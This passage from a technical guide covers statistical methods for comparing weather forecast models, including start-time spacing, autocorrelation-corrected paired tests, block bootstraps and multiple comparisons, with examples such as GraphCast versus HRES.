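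Thinning loses the least information for variables whose differences persist longest. The differences between GraphCast and HRES in two-metre temperature 12 hours ahead had a decorrelation time of nine days. If their autocorrelation decays exponentially, starts nine days apart would give about 30 effective forecasts a year, compared with 39 from twice-daily starts. For wind at 50 hPa, the decorrelation time was 17 days. Scores nine days apart would still have a correlation of about 0.35, so the simple formula would still understate the uncertainty.

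### Spreading a fixed number of forecasts

A team that can run only 36 forecasts should spread them across the year. Thirty-six consecutive twice-daily starts cover only 18 days. With Geer's autocorrelations, they are equivalent to about five independent forecasts for one model's score and 24 for a paired difference. The wider spacing raises both numbers to 36.

Spreading out the forecasts therefore shrinks the error bars on a single model's score considerably, but it shrinks the error bars on the difference between two models' scores by only about a fifth. When comparing models, the stronger reason to spread out the forecasts is that 18 days from one season cannot show how the models compare during the rest of the year.

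Some teams choose their start times at random, which is less efficient than even spacing because some starts fall close together. By the same formulas, 120 random starts within a year give about 60 effective forecasts for one model's score, compared with about 80 for evenly spaced starts. For paired differences, random starts reduce the effective number only slightly, from 120 to about 110.

### Geer's spacing table

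Geer calculated how many forecasts a test needs for a given change in the five-day Z500 score to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The table shows these numbers, with the length of the test period in brackets.

| Spacing | 1% change | 0.5% change | 0.25% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 108 (54 days) | 424 (212 days) | 1,690 (845 days) |
| 24 hours | 84 (84 days) | 327 (327 days) | 1,301 (1,301 days) |
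| 48 hours | 73 (146 days) | 286 (572 days) | 1,136 (2,272 days) |

Wider spacing reduces the number of forecasts needed by up to a third but makes the test period much longer. Geer recommended starting forecasts every 12 hours and widening the error bars to allow for autocorrelation, and called the supposedly safer spacing of a day or even ten days a poor strategy.

When ECMWF tests a change to IFS, the modified system must produce its own analyses by processing observations for every day of the test period, even days when no forecast starts. This usually takes much more computation than the forecasts themselves. A test with 48-hour spacing needs 138 fewer forecasts but 360 more days of analyses.

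A learned model that starts from ERA5 uses existing analyses, so the team only has to compute the forecasts. With two years of test data, the team can detect the same 0.5% change using 286 forecasts started two days apart as it can using 424 started twice daily, with a third less computation. The longer period also contains more varied weather and gives some indication of how much the result changes between years. Spacing the forecasts more than two days apart doesn't reduce the computation further, because the test still needs 286 independent forecasts.

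Many teams have only one suitable year of test data. Pathak and colleagues set aside all data from 2018 onwards for testing but used only 2018, because the matching IFS forecasts were readily available. Even with a single year, starting forecasts twice a day gives the most precise comparison. FourCastNet could produce a week-long forecast in less than two seconds, so running all 730 forecasts would have taken under 25 minutes, not counting the time to read the data and compute the scores.

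### Start times in recent evaluations

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how many start times they use. Choi and Hong scored Astra on all 732 twice-daily start times in 2020, as Bonev and colleagues had done for FourCastNet 3.

Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) used 56 start times in *Xaurora*. Their model turns Aurora, an existing learned model that makes single forecasts, into one that makes ensembles. They justify using 56 start times by saying that it saves computation and storage, and that another team obtained statistically significant results from only 28.

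In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) tested ATLAS, a family of three learned ensemble models. They started forecasts at 00 UTC on the 2nd and 16th of every month of 2020, and also on the 8th from January to April.

Other recent choices fall in between. *One2N* (2026) presents a learned model with a 0.07° grid and compares three models on the same 120 random start times from 2023. *HealDA* (2026) tests a learned system for producing initial conditions and averages over 128 start times in 2022. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) compares the IFS and AIFS ensembles on 100 random forecasts from July to November 2025.

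| Model or comparison | Start times | Test period | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 732 | 2020 | Every 12 hours |
| Astra | 732 | 2020 | Every 12 hours |
| HealDA | 128 | 2022 | 06 and 18 UTC, or 00 and 12 UTC |
| One2N | 120 | 2023 | Random |
| IFS and AIFS ensembles | 100 | July–November 2025 | Random |
| Xaurora | 56 | 2022 | Evenly spread, 00 or 12 UTC |
| ATLAS | 28 | 2020 | Two or three a month, 00 UTC |

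Computing time explains some of these differences, because ensemble models need many forecasts for each start time. At 60 seconds per forecast, running 50 FourCastNet 3 members from each of 732 start times takes about 610 hours on one graphics processor.

ATLAS-SI, the most accurate of the three ATLAS models, takes 94 seconds per six-hour step. If that time is for a single member, a 15-day forecast with 56 members takes 88 processor-hours. The 28 start times then take about 2,500 processor-hours, and a full year of twice-daily starts would take about 64,000. ATLAS-CRPS takes only 3.3 seconds per step, so it could run the full year in slightly less processor time than ATLAS-SI needs for 28 start times.

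Xaurora takes seven minutes to produce a 15-day forecast, and Walt and colleagues ran ten ensemble members. Forecasts for a full year would have taken about 850 processor-hours, more than the 670 they used to train the model.

Storage is easier to avoid. Choi and Hong score each quarter-degree forecast as the model produces it, so they do not need to save the full fields. Their code's scores for GenCast's forecasts matched those from WeatherBench 2 to within about three parts per million.

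A team can also run fewer ensemble members from more start times. Fifty-six members from 28 start times make 1,568 forecasts, enough for ten members from 156 start times. Some versions of the ensemble scores correct for the number of members, so a smaller ensemble need not bias the average. But it makes each score noisier, so the change helps only if most of the variation in the paired differences comes from the weather.

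### What 28 or 56 start times can detect

Kossaifi and colleagues write that their 28 start times give "more than enough statistical power" for comparison with their baseline, GenCast. They paired the scores of each ATLAS model with GenCast's and tested the average difference at each lead time. ATLAS-SI was significantly more accurate than GenCast out to about seven days. Beyond that, they could not distinguish the two models "at our chosen sampling".

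The first result shows that 28 start times were enough to detect differences of that size, but they may not be enough for smaller differences or for another pair of models. The lack of a significant difference after day seven is only weak evidence that the models are equally accurate, because paired differences vary more at longer lead times.

The next table gives an idea of how large an average difference in the Z500 score must be to reach significance. The calculation uses the standard deviation of the paired differences between Geer's control run and a noise run that differed from it only in rounding errors. The figures for 28 and 56 forecasts assume independence, and those for 730 include Geer's correction for twice-daily starts.

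| Lead time | Standard deviation | 28 forecasts | 56 forecasts | 730 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.48 m | 0.19 m | 0.13 m | 0.04 m |
| 5 days | 1.62 m | 0.63 m | 0.43 m | 0.14 m |
| 7 days | 3.63 m | 1.4 m | 1.0 m | 0.3 m |
| 10 days | 8.30 m | 3.2 m | 2.2 m | 0.7 m |

On day five, these thresholds are about 1.7%, 1.1% and 0.4% of the RMSE. On day ten, Geer found that even 1,000 forecasts would not be enough to detect a real change of 0.5%.

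To be detected reliably, a true difference must be larger than the threshold in the table. If it equals the threshold, the measured difference will fall below the threshold about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times the threshold, which is 2.4% on day five with 28 forecasts.

Geer's experiment with removing one satellite instrument shows how often a test can miss a real effect. Over two and a half years, the removal increased the five-day error by about 0.5%. When Geer divided the period into eight blocks of 230 forecasts, the increase was significant in only three.

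The thresholds are only a rough guide for learned ensemble models. Averaging over the whole globe and over many members should make the differences less noisy than Geer's, which came from single forecasts in one hemisphere. But differences between dissimilar models are likely to vary more.

In the Xaurora paper, Walt and colleagues trained several versions of their model with different methods and compared the five-day Z500 error of their ensemble means over 56 start times. Two versions had errors 2.9% and 3.1% higher than the main model's, but neither difference was significant. A third had an error 2.2% lower, which was significant. The noise in the difference between two models' errors therefore depends on which models are compared, even when they have much in common.

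The 3.1% difference was not significant with 56 forecasts, so the standard deviation of the paired differences must have been roughly 12% of the RMSE or more, compared with 4.3% in Geer's noise run. A significance threshold of 1.1% would therefore have been much too low for this comparison.

### Comparing a subset with published scores

Pairing two models' forecasts removes most of the effect of easy or difficult weather, but only if both models start at the same times. A team that uses a subset of the year's start times therefore cannot safely compare its results with published averages for the full year.

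Walt and colleagues checked how well their 56 start times represented 2022 by scoring ECMWF's ensemble on them and comparing the results with WeatherBench 2's scores for every twice-daily start. Most scores agreed within sampling uncertainty, but the ensemble mean's RMSE for Z500 around day five was 3.8% lower on the subset. The score they used corrects for ensemble size, so they attribute the gap mainly to the choice of start times. One such exception is not very surprising, because they looked at several variables and many lead times.

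The gap matters little in the comparison with ECMWF's ensemble, because both systems used the same 56 start times. GenCast's operational forecasts were not publicly available, so the team had to use WeatherBench 2's published averages for that model. If the 56 start times were also easier for Xaurora, its Z500 error around day five would look up to about 4% lower relative to GenCast's than it should. That is larger than many of the differences that evaluations try to measure.

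Choi and Hong used the same start times for Astra as WeatherBench 2 uses for GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble, so their averages can be compared directly with the published ones. A significance test still requires the other model's score for each start time.

### Balancing seasons and hours of the day

Start times should represent the period the team wants to draw conclusions about. The random sample from July to November 2025 contains no northern winter or spring. The AIFS ensemble did not become operational until that July, which limited the choice, but the results still describe only five months of one year.

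Random selection from a full year can also leave the seasons unbalanced. With 120 random start times, each season gets 30 on average, but a count as low as 21 or as high as 39 would not be unusual. Evenly spaced start times avoid this if they cover the whole year. At nine-day intervals, that takes 40 or 41 forecasts. From first to last, 36 forecasts span only 315 days, and 32 span 279. Pathak and colleagues describe their averages as covering a full year but do not list the dates, which readers would need to check the seasonal balance.

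The first four months of the year contain 12 of the 28 ATLAS start times, or 43% of the sample in a third of the year. This affects the comparison with GenCast only if the gap between the models changes with the season. Averaging within each month and then across the twelve months would remove the imbalance.

The hour of the day matters most near the ground. FourCastNet's intervals are whole numbers of days, so all forecasts within each set start at the same hour. ATLAS always starts at 00 UTC, so its forecasts at lead times of one, two or three days are also for 00 UTC, which is early evening in Chicago and nine in the morning in Tokyo. A model that predicts evening temperatures well but is too warm at dawn would get misleadingly good scores in Chicago at those lead times. The six-hourly scores in between cover other hours, but each lead time still corresponds to only one hour of the day,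 so part of the rise and fall along the curve may come from the daily cycle.

Adding a half-day to the interval solves this. Starts 6.5 days apart alternate between 00 and 12 UTC, and 56 of them cover a year. Four start hours would cover the daily cycle better, but matching physical forecasts may not exist for all of them. The start hour also determines how much information from after the start time an ERA5 initial condition contains. *HealDA* uses 06 and 18 UTC to compare its initial conditions with ERA5's, but 00 and 12 UTC to compare the resulting forecasts with ECMWF's ensemble.

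For rare events, the number of separate events matters more than the number of start times. The tropical cyclone test in *One2N* has 185 pairs of a cyclone and a start time but only 84 different cyclones. Two forecasts of the same storm are likely to share errors, so the 185 results are not independent. Kossaifi and colleagues used one start time for each of 46 storms, which makes their results closer to independent. But by the same reasoning as for thinning, they could have kept several starts per storm and treated each storm as one block in the analysis.

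### Working out how many forecasts are needed

A team can plan the number of forecasts from the smallest difference it wants to detect. If *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *d* is that smallest difference, the average reaches significance with about

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (1.96 *s* / *d*)²

effective forecasts. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of size *d*.

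The team can estimate *s*, with a typical error of 13%, from a pilot of about 30 start times spread over the year. It can keep those forecasts and add start times between them later. It should fix the total number of start times before testing for significance, because adding forecasts until a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives.

Suppose the pilot gives an *s* of 12% of the RMSE, as in the Xaurora example, and the team wants to detect a 2% difference. An observed difference of that size would be statistically significant with about 140 effective forecasts, but the team would need about 280 for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2% difference. If the differences are as persistent as those between GraphCast and HRES for Z500, a year of twice-daily starts provides at most about 280 effective forecasts. Detecting a 1% difference with the same reliability would require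 about 1,100, or roughly four test years.

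## Testing whether one model is more accurate than another

When one model has a lower average RMSE than another over the same start times, a significance test compares the difference with those that two equally accurate models would show by chance. The standard test for forecast scores is a paired t-test corrected for autocorrelation. Resampling methods are an alternative that also works for scores the t-test cannot handle.

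### The paired test step by step

The test applies to one variable, region and lead time, which the evaluator should choose before looking at the results.

1. Keep only the start times for which both models have a forecast at that lead time.
2. Subtract model B's score from model A's at each start time. This gives *n* paired differences.
3. Calculate the mean of the differences, *D*, and their standard deviation, *s*.
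4. Estimate the inflation factor *k* from the autocorrelations of the differences. The standard error of *D* is *k* *s* / √*n*.
5. Divide *D* by the standard error to get the t statistic, *t* = *D* / (*k* *s* / √*n*).
6. Calculate the 95% confidence interval, *D* ± 1.96 × *k* *s* / √*n*.

If the two models are equally accurate, *t* lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of tests. A value outside this range is significant at the 5% level, which is equivalent to the 95% confidence interval excluding zero. The p-value is the probability that two equally accurate models would produce a *t* at least as far from zero as the observed one.

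The limit of 1.96 assumes many effective forecasts. With fewer, the estimate of *s* is less reliable and the limit should be larger. A reasonable choice is the t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the effective sample size minus one, which gives limits of 2.02 for 40 effective forecasts and 2.09 for 20.

To express the result as a percentage, the evaluator can divide *D* and both ends of its interval by the reference model's average score. This treats the average score as exact, although it has sampling error too. Lam and colleagues accounted for that error when they plotted GraphCast's skill relative to HRES. They calculated one interval for the difference and another for HRES's RMSE, each at the 97.5% level, and took the smallest and largest ratios consistent with both. The resulting interval has at least 95% confidence, but it is wider than necessary, and the team did not use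 it to decide significance.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Two models' average scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Readers often check for overlap, but Jolliffe and Ebert show in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better than another?* that this is a weak test. Suppose each average has standard error *e*. Each 95% interval extends 1.96*e* either side, so the two stop overlapping only when the averages differ by 3.92*e*. But if the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × *e*, so a difference of 2.77*e* is already significant.

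Two models' scores on the same dates are usually correlated, which lowers the threshold further. With a correlation of ρ, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × √[2(1 − ρ)] × *e*. The threshold is 1.96*e* when ρ is 0.5 and 0.98*e* when ρ is 0.875, which is a quarter of the gap needed to separate the intervals.

Jolliffe and Ebert give an example with 59 daily temperature forecasts from two models. The 95% intervals for the average absolute error overlap, running from 3.21 to 4.39 °C for one model and from 2.26 to 3.54 °C for the other. But the difference between the averages is 0.9 °C, with an interval of ±0.77 °C that excludes zero, so it is significant. This calculation doesn't account for autocorrelation. If the daily differences had a lag-1 autocorrelation of just 0.15, the interval would widen to ±0.90 °C and the result would be borderline.

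Comparing separate intervals instead of using a paired test loses much more sensitivity when the two models are versions of the same weather model. In the ECMWF study *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, the differences between two runs had a standard deviation of 1.76 m. If each run's scores varied by about 10 m, as assumed earlier, the correlation between them was 0.98. With 1,876 forecasts and the appropriate inflation factors, the separate intervals would overlap unless the runs differed by about 2.5 m, while the paired test can detect a difference of 0.1 m.

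Confidence intervals that do not overlap are good evidence that two models differ in accuracy, provided each interval allows for autocorrelation. Overlap is very weak evidence either way.

### A satellite instrument and a change in rounding

In Geer's experiment with the satellite instrument, removing one of seven microwave sounders from IFS raised the five-day Z500 error north of the tropics by an average of 0.18 m over about 1,876 forecasts. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.76 m, so the uncorrected standard error is 1.76 / √1,876 = 0.041 m. The *t* statistic, calculated from unrounded values, is 4.52. An inflation factor of 1.22 raises the standard error to 0.050 m and lowers *t* to 3.7.

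Two equally good systems would give a *t* this far from zero about twice in 10,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.28 m, so the instrument was almost certainly useful, but the size of its benefit is uncertain by a factor of more than three.

Such a small effect is easy to miss in a shorter test. Geer divided the two and a half years into 31 blocks of about a month, each containing 60 forecasts. In nine of the blocks, the system without the instrument did as well as the full system or slightly better.

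The noise run, which differed from the control only in rounding errors caused by changing the order of a few additions, shows the opposite danger. Its average difference over the whole period was −0.04 m, but the monthly averages ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 m. A difference of 0.7 m is about 2% of the error, or two hours of forecast lead time, which is large for an upgrade to IFS. A team that tested only in the month with the largest difference, without a significance test, would have wrongly concluded that the change made the forecasts worse.

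With the standard deviation of the full noise run (1.62 m), that month's *t* is about 3.3 before the correction and 2.7 after it, so even the corrected test would have given a false positive. A 5% error rate allows one or two false positives in 31 months, so this is not a fault in the test.

To check the error rate more thoroughly, Geer also used the southern hemisphere and scored the forecasts on days four and ten, which gave 124 nearly independent monthly tests of the noise run. The uncorrected t-test produced too many large values. The middle 95% of the results extended to about ±2.5 instead of ±2.0, which implies an inflation factor of about 1.25. If error bars are too short by a factor of 1.22, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has a real error rate of about 11%. After the correction, Geer found four false positives in the 124 tests, where about six were expected.

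Autocorrelation probably caused the false positives. Extreme values were also slightly more common in the paired differences than in a normal distribution, but averaging 60 values was enough to make them unimportant. Geer tested the two effects separately with artificial random series. Independent series with similarly frequent extremes gave the usual limits of ±2.0, while normally distributed series with the autocorrelation of the real differences gave ±2.5.

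### GraphCast and the limits of a fixed inflation factor

Lam and colleagues' comparison of GraphCast with HRES shows how much the choice of *k* can matter. Their estimates of *k* for 2018 ranged from 1.21 to 6.75, depending on the variable, level and lead time. GraphCast had a lower RMSE on 90.3% of the 1,380 combinations, and a significantly lower one on 89.9%.

For most combinations, the gap was so large that the correction hardly mattered, but for others it determined the outcome of the test. The next table compares the published t statistics with what they would have been with no correction or with Geer's fixed *k* of 1.22. Positive values mean that HRES was more accurate.

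| Variable and lead time | Estimated *k* | *t*, no correction | *t*, *k* = 1.22 | *t*, estimated *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure, 12 hours | 1.21 | −99 | −82 | −82 |
| Z500, 2 days | 1.47 | −30 | −25 | −21 |
| Temperature at 100 hPa, 2 days | 4.5 | −4.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Temperature at 2 m, 12 hours | 4.3 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Geopotential at 100 hPa, 2 days | 4.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

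A fixed *k* of 1.22 would have given GraphCast a highly significant lead for temperature at 100 hPa (about 16 km up), where the published test found no significant difference. Using the highest *k*, 6.75, would instead make the error bars for two-day Z500 forecasts 4.6 times as long as they should be. Using one decorrelation time for each variable would not solve the problem, because persistence also depends on the level and lead time.

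The results in the last two rows of the table are less certain than they look. Lam and colleagues give a p-value of 0.044 for geopotential at 100 hPa, which corresponds to a nearly normal distribution. But there were only about 38 effective forecasts, and the t-distribution for that number gives 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance. The estimate of *k* is also uncertain because it comes from the same few independent episodes. When *k* is this large, a *t* close to 2 is best treated as inconclusive.

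Among later studies that estimated *k* from their own differences, Rowell and Kupssinskü used the AR(2) model, while Martin and colleagues used AR(1). AR(1) is the riskier choice. In *Resampling Hypothesis Tests for Autocorrelated Fields*, Wilks (1997) applied AR(1)-based tests to artificial AR(2) series with equal means. When the autocorrelation at the second lag was higher than AR(1) predicts, the tests gave too many false positives, and longer series did not help. AR(2)-based tests remained accurate for AR(1) series, though they were slightly less likely to detect a real difference. Wilks therefore recommends AR(2) unless there is good reason to expect AR(1).

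### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test comes from economics and uses the same paired differences. Instead of fitting an autoregressive model, the evaluator estimates the variance of the mean directly from the autocovariances:

SE² = (1/*n*) × [ *c*<sub>0</sub> + 2 Σ *w*<sub>j</sub> *c*<sub>j</sub> ]

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the differences, *c*<sub>j</sub> is their autocovariance at lag *j* (the autocorrelation times the variance), and *w*<sub>j</sub> is a weight. The sum stops at a chosen lag *M*. The evaluator compares the test statistic, *D* / SE, with the normal distribution.

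In Geer's satellite experiment, the autocorrelations were 0.15 at 12 hours and 0.07 at 24 hours. With both weights set to 1 and *M* = 2, the bracket is *c*<sub>0</sub> × [1 + 2 × (0.15 + 0.07)] = 1.44 *c*<sub>0</sub>. This is equivalent to *k* = 1.20, close to the 1.22 from AR(2), so the two tests would reach the same conclusion.

The result depends on *M*, the number of lags included. A small value can leave out real persistence, and a large one adds many poorly estimated terms. In the original test, the weights are all 1 and *M* is one less than the number of steps in the lead time, because the errors of ideal forecasts are related only if the forecast periods overlap. For five-day forecasts started every 12 hours, that means nine lags. With equal weights, the estimated variance can be negative. Weights that decline linearly to zero prevent this.

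The Hering–Genton test is a newer version that replaces the separate autocovariance estimates with a smooth curve fitted to them (Gilleland 2023, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing in Atmospheric Science Applications*). This reduces the noise from individual lags. Like the other tests here, it tests the average difference in error. A model that is more accurate on most days can still have the larger average error if it does much worse than the other model on the remaining days.

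### Moving, circular and stationary block bootstraps

A bootstrap estimates how much an average would vary between test periods by resampling the one period available. Drawing forecasts one at a time would destroy their autocorrelation, so the evaluator draws blocks of consecutive forecasts. The moving block bootstrap works as follows:

1. Choose a block length of *b* forecasts.
2. List every run of *b* consecutive paired differences. A series of *n* differences contains *n* − *b* + 1 such runs, most of which overlap.
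3. Draw about *n* / *b* blocks at random, allowing repeats, and join them into a new series of roughly the original length.
4. Calculate the average of the new series.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.

The standard deviation of the resampled averages estimates the standard error of *D*, and the range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile is a 95% confidence interval. In Wilks's illustration, a series of 12 values has nine blocks of length four. Each new series consists of three blocks, so there are 9³ = 729 possible combinations.

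In the moving block bootstrap, the first and last forecasts each belong to only one block, so the evaluator draws them less often than the others. The circular block bootstrap corrects this by joining the end of the series to its beginning. In Gilleland's example of seven values and blocks of three, this gives seven blocks instead of five. Joining the ends is harmless for a full calendar year, because December runs into January, but for a test from January to June it would join summer to winter.

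The stationary bootstrap also treats the series as circular, but it starts a new block at each step with probability 1/*b*, so block lengths are random with an average of *b*. This avoids joins at fixed intervals and makes the result less sensitive to a poor choice of *b*, but the random lengths add noise. If both methods use their best block lengths, the mean squared error of the variance estimate is about 24% lower for the circular bootstrap than for the stationary bootstrap in large samples, according to *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (Patton, Politis and White, 2009).

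The resampled averages cluster around the observed difference *D*, but a significance test requires the distribution expected if the true difference were zero. The evaluator therefore subtracts *D* from every resampled average and checks whether *D* lies outside the middle 95% of the results. Wilks warns that a test without this subtraction is poor at detecting real differences. Wilks also divides each average by its own standard error, which makes the test more accurate.

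The bootstrap's main advantage is that it works for scores that are not simple averages. For a pooled RMSE, the evaluator draws the same blocks of start times for both models, recomputes both scores and takes the difference. Drawing separate blocks for each model would lose the benefit of pairing. Choi and Hong resampled start times in their 2026 evaluation of Astra, which uses pooled RMSE. Lam and colleagues used a bootstrap for the median difference in tropical cyclone track error, and found GraphCast significantly better than HRES from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead.

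Resampling cannot correct for an unusual test period. Geer drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of 720 forecasts from each of four sets of noise-run differences, hoping to measure the null distribution more precisely. In the set for ten-day Z500 forecasts in the northern hemisphere, the noise run's error was by chance 0.35 m larger than the control's over the full two and a half years. The bootstrap samples had the same offset, and Geer concluded that the method added little.

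### Choosing the block length

Blocks that are too short break up the autocorrelation, which makes the error bars too narrow and produces too many false positives. Very long blocks leave few distinct blocks to resample, so the estimated standard error is noisy. In Wilks's simulations, tests with overly long blocks rejected the null hypothesis too rarely.

The best length is a compromise. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, show that the bias of the variance estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/*b*, while its random error (expressed as a variance) grows in proportion to *b*/*n*. Minimising the total gives a block length proportional to the cube root of *n*, so eight times as many forecasts call for blocks only twice as long. If the differences follow AR(1) with lag-1 autocorrelation *r*, their formula for the moving and circular bootstraps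 becomes

*b* = [ 6*r*² / (1 − *r*²)² ]<sup>1/3</sup> × *n*<sup>1/3</sup>

For *r* = 0.7, Patton and colleagues give the best block length for the circular bootstrap as 13 with 200 values and 21 with 800. For *r* = 0.1, the lengths are 2 and 4. The best average length for the stationary bootstrap is about 13% shorter than the best circular length.

The table below shows the formula's results for a year of twice-daily forecasts. For the GraphCast comparisons, *r* is the value that would produce the published effective sample size under an AR(1) model.

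| Series | *r* | Block length | Blocks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of IFS, Z500, 5 days | 0.15 | 5 (2.5 days) | 146 |
| GraphCast and HRES, Z500, 2 days | 0.37 | 9 (4.5 days) | 81 |
| One model's scores, Z500, 5 days | 0.76 | 24 (12 days) | 30 |
| GraphCast and HRES, temperature at 2 m, 12 hours | 0.90 | 46 (23 days) | 16 |
| GraphCast and HRES, wind at 50 hPa, 12 hours | 0.94 | 69 (35 days) | 11 |

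Geer used blocks of four, which is close to the formula's value, for differences like those in the first row. These blocks capture most but not all of the persistence. With Geer's autocorrelations, they imply an average *k* of about 1.14 instead of 1.22.

Real differences rarely follow AR(1) exactly, so Politis and White estimate the block length from the data. The evaluator plots the autocorrelations, finds the lag *m* after which they are negligible, and uses estimates up to lag 2*m*, with weights that decline to zero between lags *m* and 2*m*. These estimates replace the AR(1) values in the general formula. The stationary bootstrap requires the corrected 2009 formula, because the original relied on an earlier result that contained an error.

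Patton and colleagues tested automatic block-length selection on 1,000 artificial series for each setting. For *r* = 0.7 and 200 forecasts, the chosen circular block length averaged 90% of the best value, and the resulting error bars were about 14% too short. With 800 forecasts, the block length averaged 95% of the best value, and the error bars were about 8% too short. For *r* = 0.1, the error bars were only 3% to 4% too short. Automatic selection is therefore adequate for weakly autocorrelated differences, but strongly autocorrelated ones require a long series or extra caution.

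### Resampling single forecasts

A block bootstrap with a block length of one is the ordinary bootstrap, which treats every forecast as independent. Gilleland (2020), in *Bootstrap methods for statistical inference*, calls the ordinary bootstrap invalid for comparing forecasts because their scores are usually strongly dependent. He provides code for suitable alternatives in the R package distillery.

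The ordinary bootstrap has the same effect as a t-test with *k* set to 1. The error rate here is the chance of declaring one of two equally accurate models better. If the nominal rate is 5%, the real rate with twice-daily starts would be about 11% when comparing two versions of IFS and 18% when comparing GraphCast with HRES on two-day Z500 forecasts. For temperature at two metres 12 hours ahead, it would be 65%.

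Resampling single start times is defensible if they are far enough apart. Walt and colleagues tested Xaurora on 56 start times about six and a half days apart, several times the decorrelation time of the Z500 differences between GraphCast and HRES. If Xaurora's differences are no more persistent than these, its start times are close enough to independent for Z500. The same is true of the 28 start times that Kossaifi and colleagues used for ATLAS. For variables that change more slowly, even this spacing may be too short. If the differences were as persistent as those for GraphCast's 12-hour forecasts of temperature at two metres, a test that resampled start times 6.5 days apart would still have an error rate of about 13%. For wind at 50 hPa, the rate would be about 24%.

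Ignoring autocorrelation also does little harm when the gap between the models is very large. Even with the highest *k* in the GraphCast comparison, 6.75, an uncorrected *t* above about 13 would remain significant after correction. But without the correction, the confidence interval would be too narrow, making the size of the improvement look more certain than it is.

The lag-1 autocorrelation of the paired differences shows whether it is safe to treat them as independent, and a paper can report it in one line. If it is 0.05, the error bars should be about 5% longer, which rarely matters, but if it is 0.3, they should be 36% longer.

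### Permuting the signs of blocks

A permutation test starts from the idea that if two models are equally accurate, exchanging their names should make no difference. Exchanging the names for one forecast reverses the sign of its paired difference. To preserve the autocorrelation, the evaluator reverses whole blocks:

1. Divide the series into consecutive blocks that do not overlap and are long enough to be nearly independent.
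2. Keep or reverse the sign of all the differences in each block, with equal probability.
3. Calculate the average of the altered series.
4. Repeat many times, or go through every combination of signs if there are few blocks.
5. The p-value is the share of averages at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Suppose a year is divided into six two-month blocks of equal size, and the average differences between the two models are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m. The overall average is 0.2 m. The six differences can take 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, of which six give an average of at least 0.2 m in either direction. The p-value is 6/64 = 0.09, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level, even though one model did better in five of the six blocks.

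With few blocks, the test may be unable to reach significance. The smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of combinations, which is 0.06 for five blocks and 0.125 for four. For example, the four separate months in Rowell and Kupssinskü's study of Brazil could never give a significant result if each month counted as one block. Twelve monthly blocks avoid this problem because they have 4,096 combinations.

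Wilks points out that a permutation test assumes the two sets of values have the same distribution if there is no real difference, whereas a bootstrap can test the averages alone. The sign-reversal test only requires the differences to be symmetrical around zero. They are not symmetrical if one model is slightly better on most days but occasionally makes a very bad forecast. With few blocks, the test's error rate may then differ from the nominal one, even if the two models have the same average error.

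### Which methods keep their stated error rate

Researchers can measure how often a test wrongly finds a difference by applying it to artificial forecast errors from two equally accurate models. Gilleland, Hering and two colleagues did this in *Testing the tests* (2018). As Gilleland describes the method, they generated two series of errors with the same mean and variance, applied each test and recorded whether it found a difference. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. A test with a true error rate of 5% should find a difference in about 50 of 1,000 cases, give or take 14.

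To measure power, the chance of detecting a real difference, they gave one model a larger error variance. They also varied the autocorrelation within each series and the correlation between the two models, both of which are normally present when two models forecast the same weather.

The Hering–Genton test was the most robust to both kinds of dependence. Block bootstraps also performed well but needed large samples to be accurate. An earlier conference abstract on the same work, also titled *Testing the Tests* (Gilleland, Brown and colleagues, 2016), reports that tests allowing for neither kind of dependence had inaccurate error rates unless the dependence was very low. Some of the other tests rejected the null hypothesis far too rarely, and some with a good error rate had little power.

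An ordinary two-sample t-test can be too cautious when the two models' scores are correlated, because it treats them as unrelated. If the correlation is 0.9, its standard error for the difference is about three times too large, so it will almost never detect a small difference. A paired test accounts for this correlation, but it is too lenient if it isn't corrected for autocorrelation. A two-sample test on autocorrelated scores has both errors, which may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

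In Wilks's simulations of AR(1) series, a moving block bootstrap test had an accurate 5% false positive rate when the effective sample size was above about 10. The version for AR(2) series needed about 12 to 15. Below these limits, the AR(1) test always gave too many false positives, as did the other tests that Wilks considered.

Most of the GraphCast comparisons had effective sample sizes far above these limits, but the smallest, 16, was only just above them. A single test year may therefore be too short for any of these methods to be reliable when differences persist for weeks.

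## Correcting for many variables, regions and lead times

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about one of every twenty comparisons between equally accurate models. Evaluations of global models usually include many comparisons. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 69 combinations of variable and level at 20 lead times, which makes 1,380 tests. If the two models had been equally accurate in every comparison, about 69 tests would still have been significant on average, roughly half of them in GraphCast's favour.

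ECMWF ran into this problem when a compiler bug forced it to repeat a set of tests with 360 forecasts each. The original tests had found a significant effect on day seven in the northern hemisphere, but in the repeat the significant effect was in the southern hemisphere instead. Alan Geer, who recounts the episode in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, thinks the most likely cause was significance tests that were too generous.

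### The chance of at least one false positive

If two models are equally accurate, one test correctly finds no difference with probability 0.95. *N* independent tests all do so with probability 0.95<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95<sup>N</sup>

This is 19% for four tests, 34% for eight and 46% for twelve.

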